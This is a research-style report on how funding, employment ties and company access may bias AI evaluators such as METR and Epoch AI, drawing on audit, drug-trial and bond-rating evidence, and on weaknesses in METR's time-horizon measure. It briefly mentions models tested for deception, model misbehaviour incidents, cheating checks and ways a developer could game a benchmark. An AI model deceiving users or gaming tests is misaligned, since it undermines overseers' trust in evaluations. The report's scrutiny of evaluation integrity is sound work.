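Shares in AI companies could become a larger source of charitable money. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic recently made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If a fund like this supported evaluators while still holding the shares, the evaluators' income would depend partly on the value of a company they test, even if nobody at Anthropic chose the grants.

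### Former colleagues and future employers

People can move between evaluators and AI companies, so asking only about current employment misses many conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that people who have just left the company or have a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

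Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR's work. One person on the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, credited a researcher who had left OpenAI to join METR, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for the job talks, so METR revealed more in that case than the checklist required.

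A ban on hiring former AI company employees would make it harder for METR to find staff, because it recruits from the same small group of specialists as the companies do. METR could more easily disclose its staff's recent jobs and take anyone negotiating for a job at a company off evaluations of that company.

Friendships between evaluators and company staff are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the legal standard of independence for accountants. That standard may be unrealistic for a field with so few specialists, but the comparison is fair when companies liken embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, as Anthropic's chief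 executive, Dario Amodei, did in September 2026.

### Coefficient Giving's links to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving's ties to AI companies matter for more than the organisations that test models, because it also provided about 96% of the donations that Epoch AI lists. Gyges writes that the foundation's primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

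Karnofsky has confirmed the marriage publicly. He has written that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, partly because of the marriage. When asked about selling the shares, he said that was his wife's decision and that she didn't plan to sell all of them, in part because they carry important voting rights. The claim about the funders' investment is less well supported, because it comes from a critic, not the investors.

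The path from Coefficient Giving to METR is less direct. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR raised in 2026, it is about a seventh of that total.

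Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy bars team members from trading in companies on a restricted list or trading on material non-public information. The foundation sometimes lets them join boards but encourages them to act as observers or just give detailed feedback instead.

These rules reduce the risk that staff profit from what they learn about AI companies, but they don't address the wealth of the foundation's donors. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so it doesn't close this gap either. A simple fix would be for foundations to publish their main donors' holdings in AI developers, so that each evaluator could include them in its own disclosures.

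For now, the links give the foundation's donors a possible motive to favour Anthropic, but they aren't evidence that anyone acted on it. An investor in Anthropic might gain from a finding that its models are safe, and also from an Epoch AI estimate that the market for AI is growing quickly.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The FrontierMath benchmark is the best-known case in which an AI company's rights affected what the public knew about a measurement. Epoch AI released the benchmark, a set of very hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but the original paper didn't mention this. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A new version of the paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

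In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Critics also worried about OpenAI's access to the problems, because training on them would inflate a model's score.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a separate set that Epoch AI was holding back, and had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

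Epoch AI later said the held-back set would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model does much worse on those 50 than on the rest, it may have learned from the solutions to the rest. But 50 problems are enough to detect only a large difference. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 50 and on another 250 would have to be about 13 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so a benefit of five points would probably go unnoticed.

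A company's rights over publication delayed a disclosure by about six weeks, and readers first saw o3's score without having had time to consider who paid for the test. The dispute didn't show that the score was wrong. A written ban on training would have been better than a verbal one, but outsiders would still have had to trust OpenAI to follow it.

Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has continued its partnership with OpenAI through two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Coefficient Giving also gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of its set of open problems. Because these problems have no known solutions, a sponsor can't see the answers in advance, which removes one objection to the original benchmark.

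### How rarely evaluation reports disclose these ties

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much information they gave about the circumstances of the tests. Each report received a score from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive) for each of nine subjects. One subject, "integrity", covers how an organisation selected and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest.

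| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports scored above zero for integrity, and all three were developers' papers about their own models, two from Google and one from Cohere. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero. Even those three papers mostly described the people whose performance was compared with the model's, not the main evaluators.

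Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so an evaluator with no ties would still get a zero if its report didn't mention conflicts of interest. A reader of such a report can't tell whether the evaluator had a conflict.

Evaluators had little reason to do better, because few rules required it. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended that reports cover integrity, and only two did so for access and resources. Practice has since improved, at least at METR, whose 2026 reports on companies open with a statement about redactions. Many aggregators still copy only a score or a conclusion, so their readers may not see such a statement.

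### When alarming results suit the company

Leicht argues that AI companies can gain from alarming evaluations as well as reassuring ones. A finding that a model is worryingly good at planning or deception supports its developer's claim to be close to artificial general intelligence. Evidence that a model could help with cyberattacks is also evidence that it is good at programming. Developers can encourage such results through the access they give evaluators.

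Leicht adds that evaluators have their own reasons to look for dramatic results, because journalists and social media reward them with attention. A headline that a model "could" deceive its users attracts almost as much attention if the model did so in 1% of tests as in 50%, but the risks are very different. As an illustration, a million conversations would include 10,000 deceptions at the first rate and 500,000 at the second, though real conversations would differ from the tests. An evaluator that wants attention therefore has more reason to show that a model can do something dangerous than to measure carefully how often it does.

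Whether a developer would welcome a finding depends on its subject and its audience. A model that finds software flaws may impress an investor, while a regulator may want to delay its release. A finding that the model's safeguards are weak is harder to use in advertising. If dependence biases evaluations, it could therefore make models look both more capable and safer than they are, and averaging many results would hide both errors.

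Evaluators can also have financial ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Transluce, which received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees, is assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is also working inside OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If either evaluator wanted to please people at Anthropic, it would have a reason to judge OpenAI harshly. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. The announcements Bak-Coleman cites don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

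Some critics suspect evaluators of exaggerating risk for reasons unrelated to companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. Leicht points to a related conflict of interest. Many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning to create work for organisations their own funders support. Leicht would have commercial firms run the tests, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide which tests to order.

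Leicht made this argument around the release of OpenAI's o1, when, in his view, worrying results had no tangible effect on whether developers released a model. Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Now that a frightening result might delay a developer's next model, the developer has much less reason to welcome it.

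## Whether the payer changes the finding: evidence from other fields

METR's own account shows that reliance on AI companies affected some of what it published, but not how large such effects usually are. Better evidence on their size comes from pollution auditing, drug trials and bond ratings, where the payer changed or different payers funded the same test.

### Three ways a payer can change a result

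A payer can influence which questions researchers ask, what they find and what they publish. For example, a company that makes an antidepressant could pay for a comparison with an old drug that it expects its own to outperform. Its researchers could score borderline patients as improved. The company could also leave a disappointing trial unpublished, so that doctors read only about the successful ones. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* gives similar examples, including research questions that favour the sponsor, unrepresentative groups of patients and unfavourable studies that are never published.

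Each problem needs a different check. Repeating a test can expose a false finding, but it can't reveal that nobody asked an important question, and people can't repeat a test if they don't know it took place.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a payer can change findings comes from India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included some common safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for filing false reports, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

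The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them in a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced.
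4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat checks earned more.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made repeat checks at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

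| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the repeat checks found, so some misreporting continued. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen and that didn't pay them, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the new system.

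The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies, gives this as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average fall depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

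Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose the assignments. J-PAL doesn't report whether false readings fell statewide. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for example if the people who make the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What central payment did on its own

The Gujarat experiment can't show how much central payment contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, a lenient auditor would have been more likely to win next year's work. Random assignment might have achieved much of the improvement even if the plants had paid a fixed fee themselves.

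When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so they had no randomly chosen group without it for comparison.

The experiment also almost doubled auditors' fees, so it addressed underfunding and financial dependence together. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the samples they reported. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much, because an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money. That is plausible, but even an honest auditor would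 have struggled to do the work properly at the old price.

### Company funding and drug trials

Medicine has far more data on funding, but most of it is weaker evidence about whether funding causes findings to differ. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

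The review reports its findings as *risk ratios*, which divide the rate of an outcome in one group by the rate in another.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |

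If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies did. In sponsored studies, the conclusions also agreed with the results less often than in independent studies (a ratio of 0.83). Some of the difference therefore seems to arise when researchers interpret their results.

The usual checklists for judging a trial's methods wouldn't have revealed the problem. Sponsored studies scored about as well as others on most items, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment.

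None of this proves that sponsorship caused the favourable results, because companies choose which trials to fund. A company that pays only for trials of its most promising drugs will get more good results than a university that tests whatever doctors prescribe, even if both run their trials perfectly. The same problem affects *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding, but companies may have chosen to fund the most promising trials alone.

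### The same drugs with different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and funded 14 trials comparing it with a rival, Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Oostrom applied this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's average advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's maker or marketer added 0.17, or 49% of that average. The effect fell to 0.14 when Oostrom allowed for how long the drug had been on the market. Oostrom also confirmed that companies fund trials of better drugs and compare them with worse competitors, so simple comparisons of sponsored and independent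 trials mix several causes.

Most of the effect probably comes from which trials get published. Oostrom found 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the data reduced the effect by about 20%. There must be many more that nobody outside the companies has seen. Only 23% of a group of 163 registered antidepressant trials appeared in Oostrom's data with results, which suggests that about four trials were run for each one with known results. If that ratio holds for the whole sample, and the missing trials resemble the 77, publication explains around 90% of the effect. Oostrom acknowledges that this calculation is rough.

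By contrast, the trial features that Oostrom could measure, such as dose, length and patients' age, explain only about 4%, though the true figure could be as high as 45%. Less visible choices, such as how closely doctors monitored patients, could also matter.

The sponsorship effect became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial that goes badly. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

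If AI evaluation works like drug trials, the most important question about an evaluator's contract may be who can stop publication. A company's right to veto a report, or to leave a study without readers finding out, could then do more damage than the fee it pays the evaluator.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

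While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category and matched Moody's. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The rise saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This makes it less likely that some other change at S&P in 1974 caused the increases.

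*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studies the same switches and disputes that the higher ratings were biased. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers later made higher profits. These agencies also became better at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. Bonsall attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer.

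Both studies are consistent with the payer affecting the rating, but they disagree about whether the new rating was worse. Companies have more reason to share good private news than bad, so better information could raise the average rating without any favouritism. But that would not easily explain a rise only among bonds with high fees or low credit quality, unless their issuers also had more to reveal.

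More recent comparisons favour neither way of paying. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Differences between agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

Investors who pay for ratings can skew them too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of their investor client. The bias was smaller when the rated company's other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because a biased rating would have been easier to spot.

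Ownership may also influence ratings. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The gap was wider for larger and longer-held investments. This strengthens the case for disclosing donors' shares in AI developers.

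### How well the evidence transfers to AI

Gujarat's auditors could look for work at hundreds of plants, but AI evaluators have few possible customers because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. An evaluator that loses one of these clients could lose much of its fee income and can't easily find another. The bond study suggests that the risk of bias grows with the fee, so the largest evaluation contracts probably deserve the closest scrutiny.

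It is also harder to prove an AI evaluator wrong. In Gujarat, the typical repeat check came ten days after the audit, and bond ratings can be compared with later defaults. Some AI results are easier to check than pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model and let someone else run the same test. But if an evaluator concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is low and none follows, the conclusion may still have been wrong, because even a high risk doesn't always lead to a catastrophe.

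Reputation may protect AI evaluators better than it protected Gujarat's auditors. METR publishes reports under its own name and experts read them, while the regulator in Gujarat barely looked at the audits it received. METR has also published harsh reviews of companies that control its access. A good reputation had some value even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge more. They think reputation works better in more concentrated markets, but add that recent US history shows it isn't enough without oversight. Reputation also works only if people eventually discover the errors, and judgements about rare events are difficult to check.

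The direction of the bias is the least certain part of the comparison. Every plant owner in Gujarat wanted a low pollution reading, and every bond issuer wanted a high rating, but an AI developer may gain from a high score on one test and a low score on another.

Developers also compete with each other, and Oostrom's data suggest that this could increase the bias. Sponsorship added 39% to a drug's average advantage in comparisons that included trials without company funding, but 83% in comparisons between trials funded by different companies. When rival companies each pay for tests of the same two products, each company's results can be skewed toward its own product.

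### What comparable evidence exists for AI

Most of the evidence on AI evaluators is weaker than these studies. METR's disclosures, the FrontierMath dispute and the map of funders behind 75 system cards don't compare the same test under different payers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund AI evaluation as a public good and insulate it by law from the companies being tested, but it doesn't measure how much those companies affect results now.

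Researchers could copy Oostrom's method fairly cheaply, because developers often publish a rival's benchmark scores beside their own when they release a model. Suppose a developer's launch announcement shows its model beating a rival's by six points, but the lead is only two points when an outsider runs both models on the same benchmark. A few hundred such comparisons would show how much the lead usually depends on who ran the test. Researchers would have to record differences in method, such as how many attempts each model got, because a developer could improve its score by choosing a favourable method.

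In another inexpensive study, the organisers would give professional evaluators identical test results, randomly tell some that the client was the developer and others that it was a regulator, and ask each to write a conclusion. This would isolate the client's effect on interpretation, though people may behave differently when no real contract is involved.

### An experiment with AI evaluators

A direct test would randomly assign evaluators to models, as in Gujarat, but vary payment separately from the choice of evaluator. Each model would get four evaluations, one under each of these arrangements:

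| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer pays | Central fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Baseline | Tests central payment alone |
| Random draw | Tests random assignment alone | Tests both together |

The fee would be the same in all four cases, so extra money couldn't explain a difference. Each evaluator would work under more than one arrangement, so the organisers could compare its findings across arrangements.

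The organisers would need a separate measure for each way a payer can change a result:

- *Questions.* Before testing, evaluators would file a list of planned tests with a neutral body. Experts who didn't know the payer would judge how well each list covered the model's main risks.
- *Findings.* Another team, also unaware of the payer, would repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model.
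- *Publication.* The neutral body would compare the planned tests and full results with the public report and count what was missing.

The organisers should also record in advance whether a high or low score on each test would help the developer, so that opposite biases don't cancel out. They should judge evaluators by how close their results come to the repeat tests, not by how harsh they are. If Bonsall is right about bond ratings, a paid relationship can bring better information, and the experiment should also be able to detect that.

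The number of evaluations needed depends on the size of the effect. The Gujarat reforms cut false reports from 29% to about 5%. If payment by a central fund cut misleadingly favourable AI results as sharply, a standard calculation gives about 40 evaluations for each type of payer, or 80 in total, which could be 20 models with four evaluations each. An effect half as large would take about 400 evaluations, probably more than the field could manage. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than the 42 audit firms that worked in Gujarat in the first year, so the habits of one or two organisations could distort the result.

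Founders Pledge's $200,000 grant for a six-month evaluation project gives a rough idea of the cost. At that price, 80 evaluations would cost $16 million before any repeat tests. That is not much less than Open Philanthropy apparently spent on all evaluations and benchmarks in 2024. Short, standardised tests would be much cheaper.

The experiment would also have to run for several rounds. An evaluator has little reason to please a developer that will never hire it again, so a single round could miss the effect. The experiment would therefore need funding over several years and access that developers renew. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation in general needs both, because project grants don't maintain a permanent team.

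Developers would have to agree to take part, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree. The organisers could use models already on sale without asking permission, but they would then learn about financial dependence and very little about *access dependence*. If developers cooperated, the organisers could also randomly choose which of them may veto a report. Evaluators would file every report with the neutral body before the developer saw it, so the organisers could compare the reports that developers blocked with the rest.

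## How faults in the sources reach dashboards and forecasts

A lack of money or a payer's influence can distort a primary measurement, but this matters to a minister or a company board only if the distortion remains in the report they read. A dashboard's editors might notice the fault and adjust for it, or pass it on. Three faults are especially easy to pass on: a list misses events, several reports share one source's error, or a test becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the strongest AI systems.

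### Incident counts when coverage changes

An incident count depends on how many incidents happened and what share of them the database caught:

recorded incidents = true incidents × coverage

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% increase. If it recorded the same share of all incidents in both years, the true number also rose by 55%, whether that share was 5% or 50%. Low coverage makes the total too small, but it distorts the trend only if coverage changed between the two years.

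If the database's coverage rose by a fifth from 2024 to 2025, then at the 2024 level of coverage the editors would have recorded about 302 incidents in 2025 (362 / 1.2), 29% more than the year before. The changes in coverage in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured coverage in either year.

| Change in coverage, 2024 to 2025 | Implied rise in true incidents |
|---|---|
| Fell by a fifth | 94% |
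| No change | 55% |
| Rose by a fifth | 29% |
| Rose by 55% | None |

A grant to an incident database could make AI look more dangerous. If the money let editors search more of the world's media, the number of recorded incidents would rise faster than the true number. An underfunded database whose editors fall behind will probably understate the increase.

### Five dashboards with one source

Suppose several dashboards estimate the same quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the correlation between any two dashboards' errors is *r*. The average of *n* such dashboards is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

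n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five dashboards count as five sources if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), and as one if they all copy the same number (*r* = 1). With an *r* of 0.8, they count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, and even a hundred would count as only about 1.25. The 0.8 is an assumption, but *r* must be close to 1 for dashboards that reprint a figure unchanged, as Our World in Data did with the 362 incidents.

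Agreement among such dashboards is weak evidence because they would agree even if their source were wrong. Suppose each of the five is typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors are correlated with an *r* of 0.8. They would typically differ from their average by only 4.5 points, but that average would be off by about 9. A reader who assumed the dashboards were independent would infer from the small spread that the average was off by about 2 points.

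The same thing can happen inside a single measurement. METR runs each AI model several times on each of its software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how often a model's runs on a task were all passes or all failures. A standard version of METR's method, which treats the runs as independent, predicts that this would happen about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time. Another run on the same task therefore adds less information than a run on a new task, but new tasks cost much more.

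### How METR estimates a time horizon

A test stops distinguishing between the best AI systems when they can do nearly everything on it, which researchers call *saturation*. Suppose the longest task in a test takes a person 30 hours, and two models complete every task. Their scores would be identical even if one model could do half of all 60-hour tasks and the other could do half of all 600-hour tasks.

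METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure to run into this problem. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.
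2. An AI model attempts each task about six times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and people check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls:

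chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

### Too few long tasks

Long tasks contribute the most to a precise estimate of a strong model's time horizon, and METR has never had many. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR (2026). This is direct evidence that more work on a measurement can make it more precise. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

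The improvement lasted only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the February edition of its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the expanded set "now nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added no more models to its chart until it released a new version in November.

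The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models have to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. In the full title of their announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

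Money explains part of the shortage. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that building tasks and timing people were "super expensive", so the team did the minimum needed for a robust result. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR has since raised far more than that in total, but longer tasks also take time to build and test. In March, Cotra doubted that colleagues at METR could create software tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of the year.

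Measuring higher reliability would cost even more. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole January set. More than 99% of them would have to be free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What METR found when it changed its assumptions

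In March, METR (2026) published a note by Alexander Barry on how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. It began with a mistake in METR's software, which had been making the curves slightly too shallow and so inflating the horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Correcting the mistake | Up to 20% lower |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
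| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 10% for others |
| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower |
| Adjusting for errors in task times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Barry also changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved on its real results, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failing a few easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. There were so few long tasks that their results did little to constrain the curve.

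Most of these alternatives give results within METR's published intervals, which are very wide. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis, and could often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. But the changes in the table all lower the horizon, so a forecaster who used the central estimate in early 2026 probably started a bit too high, at least on these grounds.

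An outside check found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. Kwa had already acknowledged that this choice shortens the measured task times, but defended it because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

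### Critics of the time horizon

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) objected that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The post also showed that a few results could decide a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range.

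Kwa agreed that the horizons are imprecise, and wrote that nobody should care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Kwa considered the growth rate the paper's main result, and thought it would hold despite large errors in individual horizons. Barry's test, which leaves out the public tasks, is fairly reassuring about gaming for most models, but less so for Claude Opus 4.6, which did especially well on a few public tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry's test also doesn't fully rule out gaming, because a developer could train on a public topic without seeing the private task.

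Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases look the same on METR's chart. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. But they warn that there could be another range of longer tasks that are all about equally hard, in which case a new model's horizon might jump without the model being much better.

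ErnestScribbler recalculated the rate of growth under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR's change of tasks in January had a bigger effect. It lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon has little to do with real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR had already warned on its website that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and Kwa had written that a horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can hand over all tasks of that length.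 Both ratios also compare company data with estimates that forecasters converted from a different index, Epoch AI's, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but they don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

Some critics think METR's figures are too high, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* suggests they may be too low. It argues for comparing models with human reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate, as METR does. The human comparison shows time horizons rising much more steeply.

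### Forecasts that use the time horizon

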